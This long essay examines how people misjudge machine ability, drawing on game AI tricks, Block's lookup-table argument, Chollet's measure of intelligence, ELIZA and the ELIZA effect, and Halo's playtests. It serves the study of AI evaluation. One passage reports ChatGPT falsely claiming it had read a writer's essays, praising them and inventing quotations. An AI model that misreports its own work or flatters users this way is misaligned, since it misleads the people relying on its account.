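# What game AI teaches about telling apparent competence from general ability

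## What behaviour can and cannot show about ability

Game AI is the software that controls a video game's non-player characters (NPCs), such as enemies, allies and bystanders. It shares some methods with academic AI but has a different aim. Academic AI mostly studies agents that perceive their surroundings and act so as to succeed. Game AI, as Kevin Dill explains in *What is Game AI?* (2013), only has to give the player a certain experience, such as suspense or a hard fight narrowly won. A simple trick is good enough if it produces that experience, and anything more sophisticated may waste the programmers' time. Steve Rabin writes in *The Illusion of Intelligence* that the intelligence developers manage to program is "painfully brittle", and that they might do better to work directly on the illusion of intelligence.

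Players create much of the illusion themselves through attribution, which means crediting a system with a mental quality such as anger, intention or intelligence. In Doom (1993), when a zombie's stray shot hits an imp, the imp throws a fireball back. This looks like rage, but as Dan Pinchbeck points out in *Trigens Can't Swim* (2008), the program contains only a simple rule. In Far Cry (2004), a player who points binoculars at two distant guards may hear them grumbling about the heat and the insects. The guards seem to have opinions and a shared past, but the game has only played an audio file. Dill observes that as long as a character's behaviour is roughly reasonable, players will invent explanations for it that are much more complicated than how it works.

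Dill describes the computer opponent in the original Warcraft, a 1994 strategy game. It had no economy to run or army to recruit. It waited a fixed time, then began creating soldiers just beyond what the player could see, and stopped when the player's defences had nearly collapsed. Good and bad players alike got an epic battle that they just managed to win. The opponent's behaviour was scripted, meaning that people wrote it in advance for situations they foresaw.

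The other story is about Kohan 2, a later strategy game that Dill helped make and whose AI won praise. Every half minute or so, the program had a random chance of sending its explorers to a place where the developers knew there was something worth finding. It also kept a rough tally of enemy strength in each area without scouting. Reviewers noticed neither cheat, and many of the intelligent behaviours they described were side effects of the cheating. They were reporting apparent competence, the ability an observer credits to a system after watching what it does. Apparent competence can also be lower than actual ability. Dill warns that a character that reasons too carefully may look random, because the player cannot see its reasons.

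Evaluators of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) also have to judge ability from outputs, and the models' workings are hard to read. Game designers know what is inside their characters, and many have published it, so we can compare what people believed about a character with what it contained. But game designers try to create an impression of intelligence, and the makers of a model may not have. Games can therefore show how an observer goes wrong, but not how often observers go wrong about models.

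### Block's table machine

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block argued against the idea that intelligence is simply the capacity to give sensible replies to whatever anybody says. The idea grew out of the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Block thought human judges were unreliable, and pointed to ELIZA, a 1966 program that people credited with understanding. But his argument does not rely on their mistakes. He let his opponents choose any standard for sensible replies, then described a machine that meets it and has no intelligence at all.

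English has a finite number of words, so the number of sequences of sentences that someone could type in an hour is also finite, though enormous. A large and clever team goes through these sequences and records on tape those that read as conversations in which one party talks sense throughout. To make the replies convincing, the team may decide to answer as one particular person, and Block suggests his Aunt Bertha. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types out its second sentence. After the judge replies, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences, and so on for an hour. In a tidier version, the programmers build a tree with one reply to every possible opening remark, one reply to everything the judge might say next, and so on.

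Block's machine can respond sensibly to anything, but he thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a good pun, somebody on the team that built it thought of that pun. Block compares the machine to a man who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other.

Block holds that, on his reasoning, a computer could still have an intelligence of its own even though people programmed it. A machine with general methods for learning and solving problems would owe those methods to its makers, much as children owe a lot to their parents, but the intelligence would still be the machine's. The table is different because a person worked out each answer beforehand.

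Not everyone accepts that a program that looks up its replies in a table has no intelligence. Drew McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, argues that rules for rewriting an intelligent program in a faster form could produce such a table automatically, and that it is then no longer obvious that the table lacks what the program had. This may be right as philosophy, but it changes little for an evaluator, who wants to know what the system will do with inputs outside the table, and the table does nothing with those.

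### The reply from size

Such a table would be too large to build. If a judge draws on 10,000 words, there are 10,000^20, or 10^80, possible inputs of 20 words, and the table needs a reply to each. A second input of the same length brings the count to 10^160. The computer scientist Hector Levesque, in *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* (2009), put the limit of what engineers could then build at a store of about 10^20 numbers, which is too small for even the first input.

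Most of those strings are nonsense, though a judge is free to type nonsense and a person would react to it. With a smaller count, the conversation only has to run longer to reach the same result. Block cites an estimate of 10^30 grammatical 20-word sentences and supposes, arbitrarily, as he admits, that 10^15 of them make sense. Eight such inputs allow 10^120 different conversations, which is roughly the number of bits the accessible universe could store, according to the physics Stuart Shieber uses in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007).

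Shieber also does the calculation with a much looser bound of 10^200 bits. The number of possible conversations multiplies with every added word, so the length at which they no longer fit in the store grows only with the logarithm of the store's size. The base-2 logarithm of 10^200 is about 670. English carries roughly one bit of information per character, because the earlier letters make most later ones easy to guess, so the limit is about 670 characters, which is some 140 words or less than a minute of speech. Even if the storage estimate were too low by a factor of 10^1000, the possible five-minute conversations would still not fit. Shieber later allowed for the time signals need to cross so large a store, in *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014), which lowered the limit to about 27 seconds. For a store one mile in radius, with a terabit in every cubic centimetre,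 the limit is under six seconds.

A machine with a partial table could still get lucky with the questions it is asked, but Shieber calculates how unlikely this is. Suppose a system can reply sensibly to fewer than half of all possible inputs, and a tester draws k inputs at random. The chance that the system handles more than three quarters of them is below e^(−k/16), which is about 1 in 500 for 100 inputs and about 1 in 10^27 for 1,000. The tester must be free to choose the questions, though. Shieber describes the "cooked demo", in which the questioner keeps to a line of conversation the developers have prepared. Someone reading the transcript cannot tell it from an honest test.

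Levesque makes the same point with arithmetic. He imagines a person in a room who cannot add and who receives lists of twenty ten-digit numbers. The person could look up the sums in a book, but a book covering every possible list would need 10^200 entries, so it cannot exist, and one with only 10^20 entries would contain a randomly chosen list about once in 10^180 tries. A different book, about the size of a pamphlet, could hold a table of single-digit sums and instructions for working through the columns from right to left and carrying. Levesque argues that a person who memorises the pamphlet has learned to add, and since the full book of sums is impossible, correct sums at this scale are good evidence that the person is adding.

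Block anticipated the objection. He was attacking a definition, so the machine only had to be logically possible, and Shieber grants him this. But Shieber is asking a different question, which is also the evaluator's question, about what could be inside a system that somebody has actually built.

Where the range of inputs is short or narrow, a lookup table could well be producing the behaviour. Levesque reckons that storing all the sums of two ten-digit numbers is just about feasible, and he mentions a talker who says nothing but "I love the Yankees!" and passes for a fanatical baseball fan. A fixed set of test questions is also narrow. Ten thousand questions and their answers fit easily on a phone, and a large language model has room for far more. The size argument therefore rules out a table as the explanation of open conversation, but not of a high score on a published test. The same applies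 to actions. Matthew Ginsberg argued in *Universal Planning* that a table of what to do in every situation must in general grow exponentially with the complexity of the domain. Game designers can keep the domain small, however, and a guard who has to cope with a few rooms and a few weapons does not need many rules.

The reply has a larger gap, because ruling out a table shows only that the system works out its answers, and its method may be shallow. The rule that controls Doom's imps would fit on a line or two. Block suggested a hybrid machine that combines a modest number of stored conversation trees with tricks like ELIZA's, and it might do as well as most people would in a long and boring test. Shieber acknowledges that he has ruled out the memorising machine but has not proved that passing the test suffices for intelligence. Levesque's step from "no table" to "real addition" is convincing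 because everybody can see what the other ways of adding look like. He concedes that for conversation we can describe the alternatives only vaguely. He returned to this problem in *On Our Best Behaviour* (2014), which starts from the fact that simple tricks can produce a good semblance of intelligent behaviour.

### Skill and the acquisition of skill

If a system is neither a table nor obviously a bag of tricks, a tester needs some other way to separate a narrow skill from a broad ability. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, offered one in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argues that we can reasonably infer a general ability from a person's skill at chess, because nobody is born knowing the game and the ability to learn it would also serve for many other things. The inference fails for a chess program, which acquired its skill in another way. Chollet argues that with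 enough built-in knowledge or training data, developers can give a system as much skill at a given task as they want, and its score will reveal little about how it would manage with anything else.

He therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. The measure accounts for the range of tasks, how much they differ from what the system has met before, its starting knowledge and its amount of experience. If two systems reach the same score on the same unfamiliar tasks, the one that began with less knowledge and needed less practice is more intelligent. The definition may not capture everything people mean by the word. One of the two voices in *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a question-and-answer commentary, doubts that it does, but finds it hard to deny the weaker claim that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence, which is enough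 for an evaluator.

The tasks have to be new, but a task can be new to the system and still familiar to the people who built it. In the 1960s Thomas Evans wrote a program called ANALOGY that solved geometric puzzles of the kind found in intelligence tests. Evans knew the form of the puzzles and coded the solution himself, so in effect, as Chollet says, the developer was taking the test. ANALOGY is a real example of Block's pun. Chollet's remedy is to treat the developers as part of the system and to require tasks that neither they nor the system have seen. Generality, in this sense, is the ability to do well on such tasks. A household robot that could make coffee in a stranger's kitchen would have a modest degree of it.

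To test for generality, evaluators use held-out tasks, which they keep secret from developers so that no one can prepare a system for them. The GVGAI competition scores game-playing programs on games that the entrants have not seen. Held-out tasks guard against contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. Chollet notes that researchers in reinforcement learning, where programs learn by trial and reward, for a long time tested their programs on the same data they had trained them on. He also argues that a test with many tasks is no better than a test with one if developers know all the tasks beforehand, and that new levels of a familiar game show only that a program can handle similar levels. Chollet proposed a set of visual puzzles called ARC. ARC-AGI-3, a test made of games no one has seen, is a successor to ARC.

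With a language model, some of the developers' work may be outside the model, in the harness, which is the software that feeds the model inputs, stores its notes, gives it tools and carries out its actions. For a video game, the harness might turn the screen into text, keep a list of the places visited and convert the model's replies into button presses. If it also includes a route-finder that people wrote, some of the score reflects their work rather than the model's ability. A poor harness makes a model look less able than it is. For example, if the harness leaves out the part of the screen that shows a door, even a very able model will not find the door.

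## ELIZA, the 1966 program that people credited with understanding

Block and many others have used ELIZA to show that people are poor judges of machines. The program built its replies from a short list of keywords and rules for rearranging the user's own words, not from stored conversations, so it could reply to anything anyone typed. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, described the method in *ELIZA* (1966) in enough detail for a reader to work through it by hand. People at MIT talked to the program through a typewriter connected to a shared computer, and he hoped that publishing the method would change their minds about it. Once someone explains such a program in plain language, he wrote, "its magic crumbles away", and the observer thinks "I could have written that".

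### How ELIZA produced a reply

ELIZA kept everything it needed for a particular kind of conversation in a separate file called a script. The best-known script, Doctor, parodies a psychotherapist who gives no advice and mostly turns the patient's remarks into questions. A script consists mainly of keywords with rules attached, and the largest one Weizenbaum had tried by 1966 contained about 50 keywords.

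Suppose a user types "I know everybody laughed at me." The program reads the sentence from left to right, looking up each word and swapping the first and second person, so "I" and "me" both become "you". It finds two keywords, "I" and "everybody". Each keyword has a rank, which is 0 for "I" and 2 for "everybody". The program therefore works with "everybody", although "I" came first. Weizenbaum ranked the words this way because people who say "everybody" or "always" usually have a particular person or event in mind.

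The program then applies a decomposition rule, a pattern that cuts the sentence into numbered parts. The pattern for "everybody" is any number of words, then "everybody" or a similar word, then any number of words. It produces three parts: "you know", "everybody" and "laughed at you". A reassembly rule builds the reply out of stock words and one or more of these parts. The first such rule in the Doctor script is "Really," followed by part 2, so ELIZA types "Really, everybody". The next time a sentence fits the pattern, the user gets "Surely not everybody", and the time after that, "Can you think of anyone in particular". The program goes through the whole list before it repeats itself, which helps hide how short the list is.

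Without the ranks, the program would have chosen the keyword "I" and tried its patterns in order. Only the last pattern, which fits any sentence, would have matched, and the reply would have been "You say you know everybody laughed at you". Other rules make better use of the user's words. One turns "You are very helpful" into "What makes you think I am very helpful", and it would do the same with any other words in place of "very helpful", whatever they meant.

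When a sentence contains no keyword, ELIZA usually prints a remark that fits almost anywhere, such as "Please go on". It also has a more impressive fallback. Whenever "my" is the highest-ranking keyword in a sentence, the program stores a reworded copy, which it may print later when it finds no keyword. In the conversation Weizenbaum published, the user mentions early on that "my boyfriend made me come here". Much later, the user is discussing a father who is afraid of everybody, and ELIZA prints a question about what else comes to mind. The user types "Bullies", which contains no keyword, and ELIZA prints a question about whether that has anything to do with the boyfriend making the user come there.

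ELIZA makes this move by default when it finds nothing to work with in the user's last sentence, as Noah Wardrip-Fruin (2008) points out in *EP 2.2*, part of a book on digital media that he posted online in draft. The move still looks like the insight of a therapist who has been listening all along.

Weizenbaum's choice to make ELIZA a therapist helped a great deal, because almost any reply would do, whatever users typed. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the therapist has a reason for asking, not that the therapist has never heard of boats. ELIZA needed no facts about the world because users imagined that it had knowledge and insight.

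### What people did with it

Weizenbaum wrote little about users in the 1966 paper. He reported that some had been "very hard to convince" that ELIZA was not human, but did not say how many or what they had been told beforehand. In his 1976 book, *Computer Power and Human Reason*, which Wardrip-Fruin quotes, he wrote that his secretary had watched him work on the program for months. When she tried it herself, she asked him to leave the room after a few exchanges. He concluded that ELIZA could "induce powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people".

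The story does not really support so strong a conclusion. The secretary knew that ELIZA was a program, and she may have wanted privacy for the same reason people want it when writing in a diary. In another famous story, a vice-president mistook ELIZA for a colleague typing from elsewhere. That story exists in many versions, some apocryphal, and in the transcript that usually goes with it, he types "This is ridiculous" after four replies.

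In his paper, Weizenbaum proposed getting better evidence by making ELIZA's replies gradually worse to find out when people stop believing in them, and by varying what people hear about the program before they start. In *ELIZA Reinterpreted*, Shrager (2024) argues that Weizenbaum built ELIZA for this kind of research and never meant it as a chatbot. Shrager cites an outline of such experiments found in the MIT archives, but Weizenbaum never ran them. A group at Massachusetts General Hospital and Harvard did use ELIZA in psychological research, but by Shrager's account they were not studying how people come to misread a program.

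Weizenbaum's first article, *How to make a computer appear intelligent* (1962), was about a simple program for the board game gomoku. He wrote that the creator of an "artificially intelligent" program sets out to fool people, and that one could measure the creator's success as the product of the percentage of observers fooled and the time they took to catch on. He reported neither figure for ELIZA.

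Weizenbaum thought people credited ELIZA with understanding because they spent too little time with it. Computers were scarce in the 1960s, and sessions were short. In a passage from his 1976 book that Wardrip-Fruin quotes in *EP 2.3* (2008), he says that users cannot find the program's true limits in so short a time, especially as they keep giving it new material, and so credit it with more power than it has. If he was right, the impression should fade as people spend longer with the program.

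Sherry Turkle, who interviewed and observed computer users for *The Second Self* (1984), found that some people tried to work out ELIZA's structure so that they could trick it and expose it as a mere machine. Many more avoided questions that they knew would make it talk nonsense. Turkle thought they wanted to keep the illusion going. They may also have been suspending disbelief as people ordinarily do at a play, which is how the media scholar Janet Murray understood ELIZA's appeal. Wardrip-Fruin observes that both groups must have understood something of how the program worked, since nobody can avoid its weak points without knowing roughly where they are.

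So a long, sensible transcript may depend a lot on the user's skill, much as in Shieber's "cooked demo", though Turkle's users helped of their own accord. People can therefore talk to a program as if it understood them without believing that it does.

The sociologist Harold Garfinkel went further and tested answers that involved no competence at all. Wardrip-Fruin takes his account of the experiment from Lucy Suchman's *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987). Garfinkel told students they were trying a new kind of therapy, in which they asked an unseen counsellor yes-or-no questions about their personal problems. The counsellors answered at random, but the students took the answers as coherent advice. When two answers contradicted each other, the students decided that the counsellor had learned more in the meantime or had some deeper purpose. The answers had no connection with the questions, so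 all the coherence must have come from the students. The retelling gives no figures, so we cannot tell whether a few students did this or nearly all of them.

### Free play and breakdown

Wardrip-Fruin first used ELIZA as a teenager. After the first surprise he began to play with it, and soon he was typing things like "You are going to repeat what I say in the form of a question". ELIZA turned this into a question about what made him think it was going to repeat what he said in the form of a question. Being able to type anything had made the program seem clever, but it also let him quickly find out that it wasn't.

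Garfinkel's students could not find out in this way, because a plain yes or no is hardly ever an absurd answer to a yes-or-no question. Wardrip-Fruin argues that restricting an interaction protects the illusion. He thinks that if the counsellors had chosen at random from the slightly larger set of answers in a Magic 8-Ball, unsuitable replies would soon have given them away. This is plausible, though nobody seems to have tried it. He suspects that restrictions also protect illusions outside games and laboratories. For example, the public cannot play with software that picks targets for financial surveillance. There are good reasons for this secrecy, since people would learn to evade the software, but it also protects any exaggerated idea of how intelligent the software is.

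He also argues that a breakdown can show how a system works. When ELIZA returned his sentence with the pronouns swapped and a few words added to the front, he could see more or less what the program had done to it. A tester can look for such failures. If "Everybody laughed at me" and "Everybody is made of cheese" both produce "Really, everybody", the rest of the sentence evidently made no difference to the reply. This works well with ELIZA because it has only a few rules to find. With a more complicated system, one failure may fit many explanations.

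### Two other effects

The "ELIZA effect" came to mean, among people in computing, the tendency to credit a program with more understanding than it has. In *Three Play Effects*, a 2007 conference abstract, Wardrip-Fruin named the opposite the Tale-Spin effect, which occurs when a system looks simpler from outside than it is inside.

James Meehan wrote the program Tale-Spin in the 1970s to generate stories. It kept a record of what each character knew and wanted, and worked out the consequences. If a character was thirsty, the program inferred that she knew it, gave her the goal of not being thirsty and planned how she could reach it. In one story, a hungry Arthur Bear asks George Bird where to find honey. George believes that Arthur trusts him and will accept whatever he says. The program then works out, on George's behalf, what would follow if Arthur believed there was honey in some place.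 It draws four inferences, then more from each of those. None of these imagined futures would make George more or less happy, so the program chooses based on his basic personality, and George decides to lie.

None of this speculation appears in the text of a Tale-Spin story. Meehan's thesis doesn't include the text of George's story, but it does include a similar one, which Wardrip-Fruin quotes in *EP 5.4* (2008). Tom asks Wilma Bird if she will tell him where some berries are in exchange for a worm. The next sentence is "Wilma was inclined to lie to Tom." For all the reader can see, the program might have chosen this at random. Several literary critics, Murray among them, judged Tale-Spin by sentences like these and saw nothing interesting in it. Playing with the program would not have helped them much, because users could only choose from menus, and no choice revealed the characters' speculations.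 Restricted interaction can therefore hide an ability as well as the lack of one.

Wardrip-Fruin's third case is SimCity (1989), a game by Will Wright in which the player lays out zones, roads and power plants, and simulated inhabitants move in or stay away. Wardrip-Fruin uses the term "SimCity effect" for play that leads a person to an accurate understanding of how a system works. In *EP 8.1* (2008), he explains that it begins much as the ELIZA effect does, with people's existing expectations, in this case about cities. But the traffic and crime on the screen correspond to quantities inside the program, so when a district stays empty, the player can change one thing, watch what happens and correct a mistaken idea. Wright said his players were trying to "reverse engineer the simulation", and he designed the game so that they could. Someone who experiments on a language model is doing something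 similar, but nobody designed the model to be easy to work out this way.

### Does the effect apply to language models?

*LLMorphism* (2026) points out that for most of history, almost everything that produced open-ended and responsive language was a person, so fluent language was a good sign of a mind. Modern chatbots are much more fluent than ELIZA, and *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) concludes that people are even more likely to take them for feeling agents. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) compares this tendency to seeing faces in clouds, and adds that knowing one is talking to a computer may not be enough to stop it.

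But people's tendency to see minds in language does not show that they are wrong in any given case. In *Going Whole Hog*, the philosophers Cappelen and Dever (2025) argue that people are right about current language models. They think people are extremely good at telling things with minds from things without, and would put our reliability at "well over 99%". Hardly anyone takes a refrigerator for a thinking being, or a neighbour for a mindless object. Vast numbers of people who use these models find that the models understand and answer questions, and Cappelen and Dever take this as strong evidence that they do.

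Cappelen and Dever admit that ELIZA is the most worrying case for this argument. They reply that it fooled some people briefly at most, and that even the vice-president soon lost patience. They consider the judgment people reach after some time and exposure reliable, and people needed little of either to stop crediting ELIZA with understanding. Far more people have now talked with current models, and for far longer, than ever did with ELIZA, and the impression that they understand has not gone away. In a footnote, Cappelen and Dever concede that we may not have talked with the models long enough, but they see no reason to take this possibility seriously.

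Freire and colleagues make two objections. The first, that models can become less accurate over a long conversation, is rather weak, because people also lose track of long conversations, and Cappelen and Dever argue that poor performance does not show the absence of a mind. The second is better. Even if a model stays consistent, that does not prove that users are right about what is inside it, and improved performance might only strengthen the ELIZA effect. Users would then keep their impression through a long conversation whether or not it was correct.

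Cappelen and Dever acknowledge another difficulty. We may be good at recognising people and animals, which happen to have minds, without having a separate talent for recognising minds. If so, our success so far would tell us little about language models, which talk like people without being people. They answer that we readily attribute mental states to fictional creatures that are physically nothing like us. But an author has already decided that those creatures have minds, so readers are not detecting them.

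It is also unclear why people stopped believing in ELIZA. One possible reason is longer use, and Wardrip-Fruin's experience supports this. Another is that Weizenbaum published how the program worked. Nobody can yet explain a language model that way, so people may keep believing that one understands them only because the explanation is missing. A long conversation is also a weak test if the person avoids difficult questions, as Turkle's users did.

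Still, a program's ability to withstand determined attempts at trickery is some evidence of how it works. ELIZA's rules fail within minutes when a user plays with them, and so would any similar set of rules. Shrager wrote in 2024 that language models are "essentially as lost as ELIZA" once a conversation takes a new direction or refers back to an earlier point. That is not true of current models, so whatever produces their replies must be very different from a list of keywords. Freire and colleagues are right that this does not settle whether the models understand anything, but an evaluator can often leave that question open and ask which tasks a model can do and whether it did what its output describes.

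In June 2025 the writer Amanda Guinzburg published screenshots of a conversation in which she asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent. Stone and Stojnić (2026) go through the conversation in detail in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*. Guinzburg asked how ChatGPT would know which essays were strongest, and it replied that it would read them as an editor would. She sent links to her essays and received lavish praise. Then she noticed that one reply had left out Madonna and Instagram, which she had expected it to mention, and asked whether ChatGPT was really reading the essays. It said yes, "every word", and gave quotations that were not in the essay. ChatGPT had not retrieved any of the texts.

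This was an ELIZA effect, because the replies led her to believe in a process that had not taken place. She found out by asking about details that she knew and the system could not have guessed. More friendly conversation would not have exposed it. The praise and invented quotations are what one would expect from a program that produces plausible text about an essay it does not have. But the failure is little evidence of how well the model could have judged the essays if she had pasted them into the conversation. Taking it as proof that the model could not assess writing would repeat the critics' mistake about Tale-Spin.

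Researchers also use ELIZA to check their own tests. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) describes a method for estimating the probability that a system is conscious from several theoretical standpoints. Such a method might favour anything that talks a little like a person, so the researchers also applied it to ELIZA. Each standpoint began with a probability of one in six, and the evidence lowered all of them, the highest to 0.03. Consciousness is different from ability, but a test of ability can also favour systems that talk like people. If ELIZA does well on such a test, as it has with some judges in recent Turing tests, another system's good score is weak evidence of ability.

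## Halo, where tougher enemies were rated more intelligent

People can overestimate a system's intelligence even when it does not talk. In Halo, a shooting game that the studio Bungie released for the Xbox in 2001, the player fights an alliance of aliens called the Covenant. Most of its foot soldiers are cowardly Grunts, led by aggressive Elites. At a developers' conference the following year, Chris Butcher and Jaime Griesemer (2002) of Bungie explained how they had made these enemies seem clever. Their talk, *The Illusion of Intelligence*, shares its title and much of its outlook with Rabin's piece. They said they did not know how to make enemies intelligent, only how to make them look intelligent.

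Weizenbaum proposed, but never ran, experiments on what makes people believe in a program. Bungie ran something close to one because it needed to know whether people would enjoy Halo. In one early session, more than half of the players asked to stop and go home.

### What the enemies could do

A working program produced the illusion of intelligence. Each enemy had its own record of what it had seen and heard, so a player could fool it. Its aim was imperfect, and an Elite's shield recharged just as the player's did. Bungie mostly avoided the kind of cheating seen in Kohan 2 because it wanted players to be able to work out what an enemy could and could not do.

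An enemy that noticed the player began a basic cycle of fighting. Certain events could then trigger other behaviour, such as charging, fleeing, taking cover, throwing a grenade or inspecting a dead body, and each species had its own rules for choosing. To decide where an enemy should stand, the program compared possible positions by whether the enemy could see its target from there, how far away the target was and whether there was cover nearby. The program did this for 20 to 25 characters at once, using about 15% of the console's processing power.

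Butcher and Griesemer also wanted the enemies to be unpredictable, but they rejected random behaviour and dropped a system of "fuzzy" emotions. In the finished game, definite causes had definite effects, and the variety came from the player, who never stands in quite the same place or fires at the same moment twice. Similarly, much of what seemed fresh in ELIZA's replies came from the user.

### Making decisions visible

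The designers argued that even the smartest AI is useless if the player cannot tell what it is thinking. They therefore avoided hidden states, which are facts stored inside a character that change its behaviour in ways the player cannot explain. Critics of Tale-Spin, which had many such states, thought it was simple.

In Halo, an enemy's posture shows whether it is sneaking, running or hiding, and special gestures mark particular decisions. A badly hurt Elite may suddenly charge, which players can easily notice. Bungie also recorded 5,147 lines of speech for 12 characters and linked them to 57 kinds of event, such as seeing an enemy or throwing a grenade. Butcher and Griesemer said the speech was "for flavor only", so it followed from the characters' decisions without affecting them.

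The best-known signal is that the Grunts run away when an Elite dies. At first nobody who tried the game noticed this, so Bungie kept adding clues. In the released version, every Grunt runs every time, waving its hands above its head and screaming, and about half the time one of them shouts "Leader Dead, Run Away!"

Damian Isla (2005), who worked on the AI of the next two games, describes how the rule works in Halo 2. Each character has a long list of possible behaviours. For most decisions, the program goes down the list in order of priority and takes the first behaviour that applies. When a character dies, the game notifies the others. If the dead character was a leader, the program adds a fleeing impulse to a Grunt's list for a second or two. The impulse can interrupt fighting, but not behaviour the Grunt is already using to protect itself. This temporary item on the list makes the Grunt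 appear to lose its nerve.

Isla required this kind of visibility. An untrained observer should be able to guess a character's internal state from its behaviour and predict what it will do next. A player who thinks the Grunts are running because their leader is dead is right about the cause. But the screaming and waving make a single rule look like terror, and a player who sees terror will probably imagine much more going on inside the Grunts than that rule.

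### Levels and distances that flattered the AI

An intelligent enemy in a corridor can do little except shoot, so Bungie built many battlefields with several connected routes. These let enemies flank the player, which made them look smarter. The player could also flank them and watch them react. Because such spaces easily become chaotic, the designers often added an open area between two positions with good cover, so that several enemies could fight at once without getting in each other's way.

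The level designers also told each group of enemies which area to hold and when to give it up, for instance after a certain number of deaths. The survivors then withdrew to a smaller area that was easier to defend. Nathan Sturtevant's university lecture *Video Game AI*, which uses Halo as a case study, describes the standard battle as two such withdrawals followed by a collapse. By the designers' estimate, about 80% of the encounters needed nothing more complicated. Butcher and Griesemer divided the work by time, with programmers responsible for what an enemy did over about 30 seconds and level designers for what happened over about three minutes. So when a group fell back in good order to a stronger position, a level designer had chosen that position in advance.

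Bungie mostly faked the enemies' larger aims. If Covenant soldiers stand near the switch for a tractor beam, players assume the soldiers know they are guarding it. The designers only had to avoid showing that the soldiers were just standing there.

Distance also affected how intelligent the enemies seemed. They could look oblivious to danger when a player sniped at them from far away, and they looked awkward and robotic at very close range. Bungie adjusted the range of the weapons and the distance at which enemies became active so that players would mostly fight at the distances where the AI worked best.

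These choices produce something like Shieber's "cooked demo", except that a Halo player is not co-operating with anyone. The player feels free to try anything, but the design of the battlefield and weapons prevents many of the situations in which the enemies would look stupid. The difficulty of a test depends on whether the observer can reach the conditions in which the system fails, so the observer's freedom to act is a poor guide to it.

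### The two playtests

To playtest Halo before it was finished, Bungie usually brought in 25 to 35 people who were not keen gamers and had never played it. They played for an hour in a lab and then filled out a survey. Butcher and Griesemer showed the results of two playtests, one with weak enemies and one with tough enemies.

| Players' answers | Weak enemies | Tough enemies |
|---|---|---|
| Very intelligent | 8% | 43% |
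| Somewhat intelligent | 72% | 57% |
| Not intelligent | 20% | 0% |
| Too hard | 12% | 7% |
| About right | 52% | 92% |
| Too easy | 36% | 0% |

Players were about five times as likely to call enemies very intelligent when the enemies were tough, and nobody called the tough enemies unintelligent. Butcher and Griesemer summarized this on their slides as "Smarter = Tougher" and "Tougher = Smarter". Sturtevant teaches the result under the heading "Stronger enemies perceived as smarter".

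Butcher and Griesemer gave percentages but not the number of players, which makes it hard to judge whether the gap could be chance. The percentages do offer clues to the number. All six figures for the weak enemies are multiples of four, which fits 25 players, and 8% of 25 is 2 players. The figures for the tough enemies fit 28 players, since 12 of 28 is 43%, 16 is 57% and 2 is 7%. The remaining figure, 92%, is slightly off, because 26 of 28 is 92.9%, but it may have been rounded down. The comparison is therefore probably 2 of 25 players against 12 of 28, though these counts are inferred from the percentages.

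If toughness made no difference, the best estimate of the share answering "very intelligent" would come from both groups together, which is 14 of 53, or about 26%. The standard error, which measures how far apart two groups of this size typically are by chance, is √(0.264 × 0.736 × (1/25 + 1/28)), or about 0.121. The actual gap is 0.429 − 0.080 = 0.349, or about 2.9 standard errors. An exact calculation from the same counts shows that chance alone would produce a gap at least this unlikely, in either direction, roughly 1 time in 200. The percentages would also nearly fit 30 players in the second group, and the gap would still be about 2.9 standard errors.

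So the difference is probably not luck, unless Bungie had many such pairs of playtests and picked a striking one for the talk. But it is much less clear that toughness caused it. Butcher and Griesemer did not report on their slides how players were divided into the two groups, whether both groups played the same level, how much time passed between the sessions or what else had changed. Bungie was constantly revising the game in response to playtests, so the second group may also have had better animations or clearer signals. "Tough" is vague too, since it could mean that an enemy survives more shots, does more damage or aims better.

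The difficulty ratings make the result harder to interpret. Slightly fewer players found the game too hard with tough enemies than with weak ones, though the difference is probably only 2 people against 3. The larger difference is that over a third of those who faced weak enemies found the game too easy, while nearly everyone who faced tough enemies found it about right. Perhaps the players who faced tough enemies enjoyed the game more and rated the enemies more generously for that reason. Psychologists call this the halo effect, a term that predates the game, in which a good impression of one thing improves people's judgment of others.

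Another explanation is that tough enemies live longer. Butcher and Griesemer included "Lifespan" among their points about difficulty. An enemy that dies from the first burst of fire has no chance to take cover, retreat or make a last charge, so the player never learns that it could. Players who met tough enemies would then have had more evidence and may have judged better than the others. If the same program chose the enemies' actions in both tests, its ability was the same too, and the two sets of ratings cannot both be accurate. But the error may be that players who met the weak enemies underrated them.

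Bungie could have separated these explanations by making enemies that survived longer but did less damage, so that fights took more time without becoming harder. If players still rated these enemies as more intelligent, they would probably be responding to the extra behavior they had seen. If the ratings rose only when fights became harder, difficulty would be the more likely cause. As a game studio, Bungie had little reason to find out, since tougher enemies improved the ratings either way.

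### What players missed

The designers worked hard on making Grunts flee when an Elite died, but they estimated that fewer than a third of players made the connection. This estimate was an impression rather than a survey result, so the true share could be quite different. But they had watched many people play, and they wanted the signal to work, so they had little reason to underestimate how many players noticed it.

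In an interview excerpted by Game Developer (2017), Isla said that Grunts also placed themselves in front of the Elites, as if to protect their superiors. Players never noticed this as clearly as the screaming. He said that so much happens in a gunfight that "subtlety flies straight over the player's head". Shielding a leader arguably takes more coordination than fleeing when the leader dies, yet it did less to make the Grunts seem intelligent.

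Enemies in early versions of Halo also paused briefly between seeing the player and recognising the player as hostile. Bungie added the pause to give players a chance to attack first or get away. Playtesters thought it was a bug and said it made the AI look dumb, so Bungie removed it from every character. The pause may well have been more lifelike than an instant reaction, since people also need a moment to recognise a stranger.

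The playtesters were partly right, since an enemy that stares at an armed opponent before acting does fight worse than one that shoots at once. But they mistook a limit that someone had chosen for one that the program could not overcome. Wu (2007) reports in *Teaming Up with Halo's AI*, a post on a fan site, that Bungie later restored the pause for the Jackal snipers of Halo 3, and that this made one of the most frustrating parts of Halo 2 far more enjoyable. This is one fan's judgment about enjoyment, not intelligence, but it suggests that a slower enemy can be the better design.

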